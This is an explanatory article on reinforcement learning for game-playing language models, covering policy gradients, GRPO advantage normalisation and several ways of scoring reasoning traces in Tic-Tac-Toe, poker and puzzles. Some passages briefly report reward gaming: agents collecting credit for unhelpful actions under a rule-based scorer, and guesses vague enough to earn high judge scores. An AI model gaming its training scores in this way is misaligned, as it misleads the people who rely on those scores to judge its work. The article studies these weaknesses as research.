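# Scoring the reasoning of game-playing language models during training, and why the scores must be normalised

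## What is an advantage, and why might a game-playing model need more than wins and losses?

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can play a board or card game if it receives the position as text and a small program extracts the move from its reply. Most current models write some reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning trace can run to hundreds of words for a single move. Developers improve these players with reinforcement learning, in which the model plays many games and training makes the outputs that led to good results more likely. Usually only the result of the game counts. Some recent methods also give the trace a reasoning score and use it to update the model. The score affects the update through the advantage, which measures how much better an output did than expected in that situation.

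### One turn of Tic-Tac-Toe

He, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Strat-Reasoner*, print a complete turn by a language model playing X. The board is this:

```
O _ O
X X _
_ _ _
```

Rows and columns count from 0, so (1,2) is the right-hand end of the middle row, and an X there wins. The model takes a long time to choose this move. It identifies the open row, considers whether the opponent might block, examines three other cells, then returns to the row and settles on (1,2). It ends its trace by filling in a short template, and in the last field it predicts that the opponent will play O in (1,2) next. The model's move is perfect, but the reply it predicts is impossible because X already occupies that cell and the game is over.

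He and colleagues write the output of a turn as a pair $o = (z, a)$, where $z$ is the trace and $a$ the move. The state $s$ is the text the model sees, including the position and the history of play. Only $a$ goes to the board. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, for example, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) search the model's text for a pattern like "ACTION=X" and play a random action if they find none. The trace can therefore affect the result of the game only through the move that follows it.

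*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a game as a sequence of turns, each of which is a sequence of tokens. The probability of a turn's output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so anything that makes the output more likely does so by changing the probabilities of individual tokens, in both the reasoning trace and the move.

The outcome reward is what the game itself pays. In Tic-Tac-Toe that is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and -1 for a loss, all of it at the end; in the cooperative card game Mini Hanabi both players get +1 whenever one of them plays a card successfully. (Both training set-ups add a small bonus for correct formatting and a penalty of -10 for an invalid move.) The return from turn $k$ is the sum of the rewards from that turn to the end of the game:

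$$R_k = r_k + r_{k+1} + \dots + r_K$$

In Hanabi, the return falls during the game as fewer cards remain to be played. In Tic-Tac-Toe, ignoring the formatting terms, the return is the same at every turn because the only reward comes at the end. A player who wins in four moves has a return of +1 at each move.

### The policy gradient and the baseline

The aim of training is a higher average return. That average is a sum over everything the model might write, each output's probability times the return that follows it. A small change to the model's parameters $\theta$ leaves the rules and the opponent alone and alters only these probabilities. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of the average is itself an average over the model's own outputs, and one can estimate it by playing games:

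$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k R_k\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_k \mid s_k)\Big]$$

Here $J$ is the expected return of a game and $\pi_\theta(o_k \mid s_k)$ is the probability of the output at turn $k$. Only rewards from turn $k$ onward appear beside this probability, because an output cannot influence earlier rewards. This expression is the policy gradient. In its plainest form, the method raises the log-probability of each output in proportion to the return that followed, and lowers it where the return was negative. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) traces this form to Williams's REINFORCE algorithm of 1992.

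The estimate is correct on average and very noisy. The standard remedy rests on a small identity. The probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their gradients add up to 0:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid s)\big] = \sum_o \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(o \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Multiplying this by any number $b(s)$ that does not depend on the sampled output still gives 0. Replacing $R_k$ with $R_k - b(s_k)$ therefore leaves the expected update unchanged. The number $b$ is called the baseline.

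A toy example shows how subtracting a baseline can reduce variance. Suppose a model picks between two moves with equal probability, and the game pays 11 for the first and 10 for the second. If a single parameter controls the preference for the first move, the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 when the model picks the first move and -0.5 when it picks the second. The raw updates are then +5.5 and -5.0. Their average, +0.25, is the correct gradient, but neither update is close to it. With a baseline of 10.5, both updates are exactly +0.25. The identity guarantees only that the average stays the same, and a baseline of -1000 would make the variance much larger. To reduce the variance, $b$ should be close to the expected return.

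The advantage is the return minus the baseline, where the baseline is the expected return in that state. Training makes an output more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and weights the update by the size of the advantage.

### GRPO, and two operations that go under one name

Where does the expected return come from? Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for years the usual algorithm for training language models this way, learns it with a second network, typically about as large as the model in training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper substitute, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. The trainer samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same question (64 in that work), rewards each, and computes

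$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Every token of output $i$ gets the same advantage, $A_i$. The direct extension to games uses $G$ whole games as the group and gives every token in every turn the advantage of its game. Both Yuan and colleagues and He and colleagues describe this extension before they modify it.

GRPO keeps PPO's clipped update. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a token under the current parameters divided by its probability when the trainer sampled it. Training maximises

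$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is small, 0.2 in He and colleagues' runs. Once a token with positive advantage has become more than $1+\varepsilon$ times as likely as it was, its gradient drops to zero; the same happens to a token with negative advantage once its ratio falls below $1-\varepsilon$. Many versions also include a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. It is easy to credit the clip with more than it does. It limits how far a probability moves on one batch of samples, and it puts no limit on $A$. On the first step after sampling, $\rho$ is exactly 1 and the clip is idle, so an advantage ten times too large gives a gradient ten times too large.

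The GRPO formula performs two operations. Subtracting the mean is centring, and dividing by the standard deviation is scaling; normalisation here means both, in that order. They do different things, as four games with three wins and a loss show:

| Rewards | After centring | After centring and scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, -1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, -1.5 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, -1.73 |
| 101, 101, 101, 99 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, -1.5 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, -1.73 |
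| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, -0.01 | 0.005, 0.005, 0.005, -0.015 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, -1.73 |

Centring removes an offset that all the samples share. Scaling also removes the size of the differences between them. An appendix to *SAPD* (2026), a training method for language agents, states generally that after both steps the vector of advantages for $G$ samples has length $\sqrt{G}$, however small the differences were, unless the trainer adds a small constant to the denominator.

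Centring again subtracts a baseline, but this baseline depends slightly on the output being evaluated, because the group mean includes that sample. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the only effect is to multiply the reward by a constant. The centred reward equals $(G-1)/G$ times the reward minus the mean of the other samples, and a slightly higher learning rate compensates for this.

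Scaling, which divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$, changes how much each group counts. For rewards that are simply right or wrong, Bay and Yearick prove that the update from a group is the contrast between its right and wrong outputs, multiplied by $\sigma$ if one scales and by $\sigma^2$ if one only centres. With eight samples, a group with a single success carries 44% of the weight of an evenly split group under centring alone, and 66% after scaling. Scaling therefore gives lopsided groups more relative weight, and training no longer optimises the plain success rate. People can reasonably disagree about whether this is a flaw. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dropping the division gives less weight to questions the model almost always fails, where a rare success may be the most useful sample in the batch.

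Papers use these terms loosely. Yuan and colleagues call their procedure "agent-specific advantage normalization", but it only centres. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) omits the division by the standard deviation from its formula for GRPO. Wang and colleagues report that, among released models, OLMo 3 leaves out the scaling, while Magistral centres within the group and then scales by the standard deviation of a whole batch. To interpret a claim that normalisation helps or hurts, readers need to know which operation the experiment changed and over which samples.

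### The credit problem

A model can learn a good deal from results alone. Schmied and colleagues trained Gemma2 2B, a small Google model, on Tic-Tac-Toe with game rewards and a penalty for invalid moves. Its average return rose from 0.15 to 0.75 against a random opponent, and from -0.95 to 0.0, the value of a draw, against a strong search program. In *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2025) gave every step of an episode, good or bad, the reward of the whole episode. Their 3-billion-parameter model beat a 72-billion-parameter one by 50% on Frozen Lake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes, though they also report that training varied a lot from run to run.

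That variance arises because every turn in a won game gets a positive weight, including any blunder the opponent failed to punish. In a lost game, a wrong action at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct ones after it. These errors average out over enough games, because blunders are more common in losses, but the number of games needed grows with the number of turns and becomes very large for long tasks. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on this credit assignment problem, describes it as a hierarchy with two levels, finding which turns mattered and which tokens mattered within them.

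Another problem is that a model learns nothing from the results if it wins all eight of its sampled games or loses all eight, because every centred reward is then zero. Bay and Yearick estimate that all the rewards are equal in 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math, a large collection of mathematics problems. The rate in any particular game will differ, but a model that has nearly mastered Tic-Tac-Toe must face the same problem.

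Within a turn, a low reward does not show whether the reasoning or the action was flawed, as He and colleagues note. A model can reason correctly and still choose the wrong action. Schmied and colleagues gave Gemma2 27B a set of buttons with unknown payoffs and had it use a standard formula to work out which one to press. The calculation pointed to the right button 87% of the time. When the calculation was right, the model pressed the button it favoured 21% of the time and the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time. *PaperGuide* (2026) ran a similar test with three options on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose reasoning was correct at 13.7% of steps. When the reasoning was correct, the right action followed 41.6% of the time. These are small models and an artificial task, so the rates may not carry over to current systems. The Tic-Tac-Toe turn above shows the opposite failure, a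 sound move after faulty reasoning.

GRPO cannot distinguish such cases because it gives every token of the output the same weight. Several methods estimate a separate advantage for each step, but *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) observes that they still treat the reasoning tokens and the action tokens within a step alike. Training on more games only partly helps. The policy gradient will eventually weaken a reasoning habit that loses games by leading to worse moves, but outcome rewards will never correct a false statement that leaves the move unchanged.

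In a solved game, each move can be rewarded directly, which removes the question of which turn mattered. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (Nagar and Tan, 2026) found the best moves for every Tic-Tac-Toe position by exhaustive search and used them as labels. The trained models chose a best move between 27% and 76% of the time, against at most 8% for untrained models answering in the same format. Yet on boards that were rotations or reflections of one another, the trained models chose corresponding moves only a little over half the time. They had learned many right answers without the understanding of the board that we would like them to have. Such labels are also unavailable for games too large to search completely.

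A reasoning score is meant to fill this gap. It applies to one trace at one turn, can be given before the game ends, and can separate good traces from bad ones even when every game in the group ended the same way. A judge reading the turn above could mark down the impossible reply at once. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, already included a variant that scores each step of a solution. A recent version for household and shopping tasks, *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026), uses a general-purpose model to estimate the probability that each step made progress, normalises the estimates against comparable steps and adds the result to the usual advantage. Agents trained this way reached their goals in fewer steps than agents trained with GRPO. When a simple rule replaced the model, agents learned to collect credit for actions that did not help with the task.

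A baseline does not change what training aims at, because it does not depend on which output the model produced. A reasoning score does depend on the output, so the identity does not cancel it, and adding it to the advantage trains the model to earn high scores as well as to win. *Strat-Reasoner*, the most direct test of such scores in games, uses them despite this change to get a less noisy signal at every turn. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends first on what the score measures.

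## How can the reasoning behind a move be scored?

The rules of Tic-Tac-Toe determine the score of a finished game, but they don't score the reasoning behind a move. To score a reasoning trace, a trainer has to compare it with something. He et al. compare it with the opponent's reasoning at the time. Other researchers use a written rubric, the right answer supplied by a program, or another trace from the same model. The choice matters because the same trace can score well on one comparison and badly on another.

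### Agreement with the opponent

Part of playing well against someone is guessing what they are up to. He and colleagues build their score on this, drawing on cognitive hierarchy theory, a branch of game theory about players who reason to different depths about one another. Both players write down their guesses and intentions in a fixed form. During training, a judge checks each player's guesses against the other player's text, which neither of them sees during the game. The model first reasons freely and then fills in a template with four fields that matter here:

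- OpponentIntent: what the opponent was trying to do with its last move, at turn $t-1$.
- OpponentPrediction: which move the opponent expects from the player now, at turn $t$.
- MyIntent: what the player itself is trying to do at turn $t$.
- MyPrediction: what the opponent will play next, at turn $t+1$.

The opponent filled in the same template one turn earlier, so the answers to two of these guesses already exist. The judge compares OpponentIntent with the opponent's own MyIntent from turn $t-1$, and OpponentPrediction with the opponent's MyPrediction from that turn. MyPrediction has to wait until the opponent has moved, and the judge then compares it with the move. Each comparison yields a number from 0 to 1, and the reasoning score is their average:

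$$S_t = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(S_{\text{intent}} + S_{\text{expected move}} + S_{\text{next move}}\big)$$

The judge is Qwen3-4B, the model from which training starts. Its prompt contains a short description of the game, the two phrases and a scale on which scores below 0.3 mean an unrelated or wrong guess and scores above 0.8 mean a close match. It outputs only the score. He and colleagues leave the history of the game out of the prompt, so the judge only has to compare the meanings of two phrases. This is much easier than evaluating a strategy, and a 4-billion-parameter model can plausibly do it.

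A player receives no score for its own MyIntent, which is used only to score the other player's guess. The free reasoning above the template, which makes up most of the trace, is not scored either, although the advantage computed from the score applies to every token of the turn.

The Tic-Tac-Toe turn from the previous section shows how this works. X had two marks in the middle row, O had just taken a second corner at (0,2), and X won by playing (1,2). He et al. print X's trace but not O's, so the last two columns below are invented. They are based on the assumption that O overlooked the threat in the middle row, since O did not block it.

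| Field | What X wrote | What O had in mind, or did | Possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpponentIntent | "To complete a row or diagonal" | Complete the top row at (0,1) | 0.8 |
| OpponentPrediction | "Placing X in (1,2) to finish the middle row" | X will block at (0,1) | 0.1 |
| MyPrediction | "Blocking by placing O in (1,2)" | No move, the game is over | ? |

X loses marks for overestimating its opponent. It did misread O, but this did not harm the move. The last field, X's predicted reply, has no actual reply to be compared with, and the paper gives no rule for this case. The turn scores 0.30 if a missing reply counts as zero and 0.45 if the trainer leaves that field out, so a perfect move gets a mediocre score either way. The first move of a game has a similar problem, because there is no earlier trace from the opponent to compare with. The judge also cannot detect that X's predicted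 reply is impossible, because its prompt does not include the board.

A less obvious problem is that an extra sample's prediction can be scored against the reply to a different move. At each turn, He and colleagues draw two micro-rollouts, which are additional traces and moves that they score without continuing the game from them. Both are scored against the game that was actually played. This is fair for the guesses about turn $t-1$, because all the samples share the same past, but less fair for MyPrediction. If the game continued from a move in the centre but a micro-rollout chose a corner, the judge compares a prediction about the reply to the corner with the actual reply to the centre, so an excellent forecast can score zero. Playing out every branch would solve this but require many more games.

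The scheme takes little compute in its current form. Each turn requires six short judgements, three comparisons for each of two micro-rollouts, all made by a small model that the trainer already runs.

### A rubric for the reasoning itself

A player can read its opponent well and still reason badly about what to do. A judge can assess the reasoning directly using a rubric, but someone must first decide what good reasoning looks like. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) reward abstraction in *STRATAGEM* because they want the habits models learn from games to help with mathematics and programming too. Their judge, GPT-4, reads the record of a whole game and scores it twice.

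One score is the transferability coefficient:

$$\varphi = 0.35 \cdot \text{abstraction} + 0.35 \cdot \text{structure} + 0.30 \cdot \text{principle}$$

Each component is scored 0, 0.5 or 1. Abstraction is high if the trace uses general concepts such as expected value, and low if it uses only game-specific terms such as kings and corners. Structure is high if the method could be reused elsewhere, such as going through the cases one by one. Principle is high if the player appeals to a general rule, and low if it appeals to experience. The judge's instructions include a test: replace the game's terms with variables and see whether the argument still makes sense. A calculation of each option's expected payoff passes this test, while "King usually wins, so bet" fails it.

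The other score, the evolution reward, concerns change over the course of a game:

$$\psi = 0.35 \cdot \text{deepening} + 0.25 \cdot \text{adaptation} + 0.40 \cdot \text{coherence}$$

Here each component is -1, 0 or +1. A game gets a positive score if the analysis becomes richer, responds to the opponent and builds on earlier conclusions. It loses marks if the player starts with detailed analysis and ends with "I play here". Games of one or two turns score 0 because there is too little to compare, and empty reasoning scores -1.

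Both numbers apply to the whole game, so an excellent turn in a muddled game gets the same score as the muddled turns around it. This brings back part of the credit problem that reasoning scores are meant to solve. Using GPT-4 also costs about $100 per training run. Feng and colleagues keep the cost that low by scoring only a sample of the games and giving the others the average score of the batch.

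More seriously, none of the six components measures whether the reasoning is correct. Feng and colleagues print an example from Kuhn poker, a game with three cards (Jack, Queen and King) in which each player stakes one chip, receives one card and may bet one more chip. Their trained model holds the Jack, faces a bet and writes, "Folding: 0 expected loss. Calling: risk 2 chips". They present this as a formal calculation of expected value, but under the usual stakes the two figures are inconsistent. Folding loses 0 chips and calling risks 1 if one ignores the chip already staked; if one counts it, the figures are 1 and 2. The conclusion to fold is still right, because a Jack cannot beat either of the other cards. But the passage uses the vocabulary that the rubric rewards, and no component would penalise its error. Nor would any component penalise the untrained model's mistake in the same example,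 where it takes its Jack for a King.

### Questions with known answers

A program can check some parts of a trace exactly. In *GAMEBoT*, Lin, Roberts and colleagues (2025) break the decisions in eight games into two or three subproblems each and write programs that compute the answers. In Pong, the model has to state which way the ball is moving and where it will reach the paddle. In Tic-Tac-Toe, it has to identify any immediate winning moves for itself and for its opponent.

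On the board above, the winning move is (1,2) for X and (0,1) for O. X's trace correctly identifies its own winning move. It also includes the possibility that O might complete the top row at (0,1), but then rules this out after mixing up whose turn it is. Comparing the trace with O's template would never detect this confusion, but a program would detect it immediately, provided the model had to state its answer.

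*GAMEBoT* is a benchmark, so Lin and colleagues did not train any models. They ran 17, mostly from 2024, against one another. The best, GPT-4o, averaged only 0.52 out of 1 on the subproblems. Those models are old now, but comparing their subproblem scores with their game results is still useful. Models that scored higher generally did better in the games, and the exceptions show what such a score can miss.

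Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best subproblem score in Pong, 0.97, but five other models got better results in the game. It predicted where the ball would arrive, then tried to centre the paddle exactly there. Because the game skips frames, the paddle sometimes jittered around the target and missed. No subproblem covered the decision to centre the paddle. Conversely, DeepSeek-R1 drew 8-8 with o1-preview in Connect Four, yet scored 0.18 on the subproblems against o1-preview's 0.85. Lin and colleagues attribute this to R1's long, hesitant reasoning, which often ended without the intermediate answers they required, so R1 lost marks for not reporting those answers, however well it had reasoned.

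Such checks take almost no compute to run, but they are laborious to write because every game needs its own subproblems and somebody has to work out which questions matter.

*VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea in training, for models that see the game as an image. The model describes the current state, chooses an action and predicts the next state. A language model still judges the descriptions, because they can be free text, but it is given both true states from the simulator. One of the tasks is Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The next position follows from the rules, so a wrong prediction is a mistake about the game. In a two-player game, a wrong prediction may only mean that the opponent made a surprising move.

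It is hard to tell how much the accuracy score adds, because the full method introduced it together with a new way of passing credit from turns to tokens. Across five tasks, models that reasoned freely averaged 0.67, models that had to write the description and the prediction averaged 0.76, and the full method averaged 0.82. Requiring the description and the prediction seems to have helped at least as much as scoring their accuracy.

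### One trace against another

A judge that scores each trace out of 1 has to apply the same standard every time, and its scores tend to drift. In *Reasoning Arena*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoid this by showing the judge two traces for the same problem and asking which is better. They train on mathematics and science problems with checkable answers, and compare traces only when all eight sampled answers are right or all eight are wrong. In those cases the outcome reward provides no training signal, as the previous section explained.

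Comparing every pair among eight traces takes 28 judgements. Zhou and colleagues need at most 18, because they compare each new trace with only three earlier ones: the current best, the current worst and the one in the middle. The first three traces have fewer than three earlier traces to be compared with, so the maximum is $0 + 1 + 2 + 5 \times 3 = 18$. The order within each pair is random, because judges tend to favour one position.

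The traces have now faced opponents of different strength, and a simple count of wins would be unfair. Zhou and colleagues therefore fit a Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from incomplete tournaments. It gives each trace $i$ a strength $\beta_i$ such that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

The fitting procedure finds the trace strengths that best fit the verdicts, with a penalty that keeps them from becoming extreme. A win over a strong trace counts for more than a win over a weak one. A final step rescales the strengths so that the best trace in the group gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

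They also tested having the judge mark each trace separately as 0, 0.5 or 1. The separate marks led to an average score of 51.3 across six benchmarks, compared with 53.5 for the full tournament and 53.9 for the 18-comparison version. This favours comparing traces in pairs, but a finer scale might have closed some of the gap, because eight traces with only three possible marks will often tie.

A ranking shows only which trace is better, so the best of eight bad traces still gets a 1. In one of the printed verdicts, the problem is to count the possible totals after ten quiz questions, when the points for each question depend on the previous answer. The correct number is 27. One trace guesses 41 with hardly any argument. The other claims from small cases that $n$ questions allow $2n$ totals, and answers 20. The judge preferred the second trace, partly for its logic and partly because 20 is closer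 to 27. But closeness means little in a counting problem, and the pattern already fails at four questions, which allow nine totals, not eight.

The judge could measure that distance only because Zhou and colleagues put the correct answer in its prompt. A game position comes with no such answer unless a solver supplies one. Tournaments would otherwise suit games well, since traces sampled at the same turn all concern the same position. But they would take more compute than He and colleagues' method, because the main judge in *Reasoning Arena* has 685 billion parameters.

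### Scoring the move and leaving the reasoning alone

If a solver is available, a trainer can skip the reasoning and score the move. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAST* (a different team from the one behind *VAGEN*), do this for Sokoban, Minesweeper and the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour. Let $N(s)$ be the smallest number of moves that solves the puzzle from position $s$. The score of a move is the distance it saves:

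$$N(s_t) - N(s_{t+1})$$

A best move scores +1, a wasted move scores 0, and a step backwards gets a negative score. A push that makes the puzzle unsolvable scores $-N(s_t)$, which is −12 with twelve moves to go. A few such scores could dominate an update, so *CAST* applies the function asinh, which barely changes small numbers and shrinks large ones, and then divides by the root mean square of the batch. It does not centre the scores, so that 0 still means "no progress". On Sokoban, leaving out either asinh or the division lowered the final success rate, and leaving out asinh lowered it more.

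They add the result to the usual advantage from the game's outcome and assign the sum to every token of the turn, including the reasoning. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with the solver's score solved 62.1% of puzzles on average, compared with 44.7% without it. The solver took less than 0.01% of the training time.

On the Tic-Tac-Toe turn above, a score of this kind would give X full marks for (1,2). Training on that score would make everything X wrote more likely, including the impossible prediction at the end of the trace, because a score for the move does not distinguish sound reasoning from muddled reasoning that happens to reach a good move. Its great advantage is that the model cannot raise it by changing the wording alone. It requires a solver or a good substitute. On Rush Hour, Wang and colleagues replaced their solver with a trained value network and lost only a little performance.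 All three of their games are for one player, though. When an opponent is trying to prevent a win, the shortest route to one is no longer a well-defined distance, and the solver would have to value positions under best play by both sides.

### What does a high score prove?

Judges agree fairly well when they apply Feng and colleagues' rubric. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash rescored about 200 of the games that GPT-4 had scored. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was between 0.61 and 0.71 for every pair of judges, and the rank correlations were between 0.71 and 0.82. Five human raters, who assessed traces for abstraction and progress, also agreed well. Different readers can therefore recognise what the rubric describes, but their agreement doesn't show that it is good reasoning, since they could all give the poker calculation above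 a high score for abstraction.

There is much less evidence for He and colleagues' judge. They had several other models score representative pairs of phrases, but they report the results for only one pair. The scores of six models on that pair, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5, ranged from 0.85 to 1.00. The two phrases were a close match, so the result doesn't show how the judges would score a wrong or half-right guess.

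In the same example, the guess was "Prevent opponent's diagonal", and the opponent's actual intent was "placing X in (0,2) to block diagonal". All six models gave the guess nearly full marks even though it doesn't specify a square. Almost every sensible move in Tic-Tac-Toe either blocks a line or builds one, so a player that always guesses one of these will rarely be far wrong. Training on the score rewards such guesses, whether or not models learn to exploit this in practice. One could test for the problem by scoring each guess against intents from unrelated turns. A guess that matches those equally well contains no information about this opponent. He and colleagues do not report such a test. MyPrediction is less exposed to this problem because the opponent's next move is a particular square or card.

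Accurate beliefs also help only if the model acts on them, and this assumes that the written reasoning drives the move at all. As the previous section described, Gemma2 27B often worked out the right button but pressed a different one. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) addresses a related failure on longer tasks, where agents often stop too early and guess.

In some games, moreover, a good opponent is hard to predict on purpose. Mini Hanabi is not one of them: the players cooperate, a predictable partner is a useful one, and a high agreement score is decent evidence of good play. Kuhn poker is different. Suppose the first player checks (declines to bet) and the second player bets. If the second player did this only with a King, the first player would fold every Queen and the King would earn nothing extra. The second player must therefore sometimes bluff with the Jack.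 Let $b$ be the probability of betting with a Jack, and let the King always bet. A first player with the Queen loses 1 chip by folding. Calling wins 2 against a Jack and loses 2 against a King, and the odds of Jack to King are $b$ to 1. The two options are equally good when

$$\frac{2b - 2}{b + 1} = -1, \qquad \text{so } b = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

If the first player always checks, which is one of the optimal ways to play, the same kind of calculation shows that a player holding the Queen should call a bet a third of the time. Even someone who could see the Queen could then predict the response correctly at most two-thirds of the time, by always predicting a fold. A real player does not see the card, which adds further uncertainty.

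A perfect reasoner therefore cannot get a perfect score against a good poker player, and its score would rise if the opponent became worse and more predictable. This limit matters less than the noise in the score, since in a third of these hands the best available forecast is wrong and a trace that predicted the call scores higher. The noise averages out over many hands, but He and colleagues introduced the reasoning score as a less noisy signal than the result of the game, and in poker some of the same luck affects the score.

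## How is a score turned into an advantage, and which samples is it compared with?

A reasoning score of 0.8 is good if comparable traces get 0.6 and poor if they get 0.9, so training requires a choice of which traces to compare. He and colleagues compare each trace's score with the scores of other traces that the same model writes at the same turn of the same game. They compare the return with the returns for every turn that player took in the batch. The hybrid advantage adds the two results.

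### One training step in *Strat-Reasoner*

Training starts with a batch of complete games. The two players are separate models. Each has its own small set of trainable weights on top of Qwen3-4B and learns only from its own side of the games.

When the games are over, the trainer goes back to every turn, gives the model the text it saw at that point and has it write $M$ micro-rollouts. He et al. do this after the games rather than during play so that they can send turns from many games to the model at once. This saves time on text generation, which takes 50% to 60% of each training step.

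The judge then scores every micro-rollout against the game as played and ignores the opponent's own micro-rollouts. The trainer now has $M$ scores for turn $t$ and normalises them within the turn:

$$A^{(i)}_{\text{reasoning},t} = \frac{S^{(i)}_t - \text{mean}(S^{(1)}_t, \dots, S^{(M)}_t)}{\text{std}(S^{(1)}_t, \dots, S^{(M)}_t)}$$

The return gets simpler treatment. The trainer takes the return from turn $t$ and subtracts the average over all of that player's turns in the batch. It does not divide by anything:

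$$A_{\text{return},t} = R_t - \text{mean}(R)_{\text{batch, role}}$$

The hybrid advantage is the sum of the two, with a weight of 0.2 on the reasoning term:

$$A_{\text{hybrid},t} = A_{\text{return},t} + 0.2\, A_{\text{reasoning},t}$$

Suppose the batch contains three games of Tic-Tac-Toe. X wins the first in three moves, wins the second in four and loses the third after making three. If we ignore the small formatting terms, X's return is +1 at seven turns and -1 at three, which averages 0.4. Subtracting this average gives every turn in the won games a return advantage of +0.6 and every turn in the lost game one of -1.4.

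If the trainer draws four traces at X's second move in the first game, and they score 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, the mean is 0.8 and the sample standard deviation is 0.082. He and colleagues draw only two traces, which has its own side effects.

| Score | Normalised | Times 0.2 | Hybrid advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +1.22 | +0.24 | 0.84 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | -1.22 | -0.24 | 0.36 |

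The sample standard deviation divides the sum of the squared differences by three. Dividing by four, as in the earlier GRPO examples, gives normalised scores of ±1.41 and hybrid advantages of 0.88 and 0.32 for the highest and lowest scores. He and colleagues don't specify which version they use.

### Does the model learn from the extra traces?

The table gives all four traces a hybrid advantage, but it is unclear how many of them the model trains on. The training objective in He et al. averages over the responses played in the games, so the micro-rollouts seem to serve only as a comparison. But their formula for the reasoning term gives each micro-rollout a value, and they do not explain which value the played response receives.

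The paper's description of the sampling is inconsistent about whether the $M$ samples include the response that continues the game. In one passage they do, so the played response has a score like the others, and if it is the best of the four above, its hybrid advantage is 0.84. In the next passage, the model writes all $M$ samples after the game, so the played response has no score unless the judge scores it separately.

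The trainer might instead update on all the micro-rollouts, giving each its own reasoning term and the turn's return advantage. This would use more of the text the model has already generated. But the game continued from a different response, so the return contains no information about the extra traces. Adding +0.6 to a trace that was never played would leave the expected update unchanged, as a baseline does, and would only add noise. The trace's reasoning term would still be informative. The paper does not specify which samples the trainer uses, so anyone reproducing the method will have to check the published code.

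### Why the score stays with its own turn

The return at turn 1 includes rewards from turn 4 because the first move helps determine what happens later. He et al. do not add up reasoning scores across turns in this way. They argue that good reasoning later in the game need not mean the current turn was good, so crediting it to the current turn would introduce bias.

With raw scores, a player could raise its later scores by steering the game into positions where the opponent has only one reasonable reply, since such replies are easy to predict. Those positions may not be good for the player.

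Normalising the scores within a turn makes them add up to zero, so a typical trace at turn 4 has an expected score of zero whatever the model wrote at turn 1. Adding that later score to the advantage at turn 1 would no longer reward steering, but it would add noise, which is still a good reason not to do it.

Some parts of the reward might also be better applied only to the step they concern. *EG-GRPO* (2026), a method for training search agents, applies the penalty for a badly formatted final answer to the last step alone, so that it does not count against sound earlier steps. In *Strat-Reasoner*, the penalty of -10 for an invalid move is part of the reward, so it enters the return of every earlier turn. If X's loss in the example had come from an invalid third move, X's average return would fall from 0.4 to -2.3, and every turn in the won games would have an advantage of +3.3 instead of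 +0.6. A real batch is larger, so a single invalid move would shift the average much less.

### Which turns are comparable?

The ideal baseline is the expected return or score in the exact situation the model faced. Micro-rollouts estimate it directly because they are all responses to the same text. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) does something similar for teams of cooperating models. At each turn, it samples several candidate actions from the current state and compares each one only with the others from the same agent at that turn.

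GiGPO, another variant of GRPO, avoids this extra sampling by looking for repeated states in the trajectories it already has. As *T²PO* (2026) describes the procedure, the trainer lists every state that occurred in a group of trajectories, collects the actions taken from each one and normalises their returns within that collection. In Tic-Tac-Toe this would work well at the first move, where every game has the same empty board. In a longer game, most late positions occur only once, so there is no other sample to compare them with. *EG-GRPO* handles this with three levels of grouping. It starts with steps taken from identical states of knowledge and moves to a wider group whenever the narrow one has too few samples.

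A trainer could also group turns by their number, comparing second moves with second moves. Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *A²TGPO*, tested this grouping for agents that answer questions by searching. They measured how similar the accumulated text was across different attempts at one question. Similarity averaged 0.62 for attempts at the same turn and 0.38 for attempts at different turns. But same-turn similarity fell from 0.86 at turn 1 to 0.42 at turn 5, as the attempts diverged. The groups also shrink, because some attempts finish early. When only one attempt remains at a turn, *A²TGPO* sets its turn score to zero and relies on the outcome reward.

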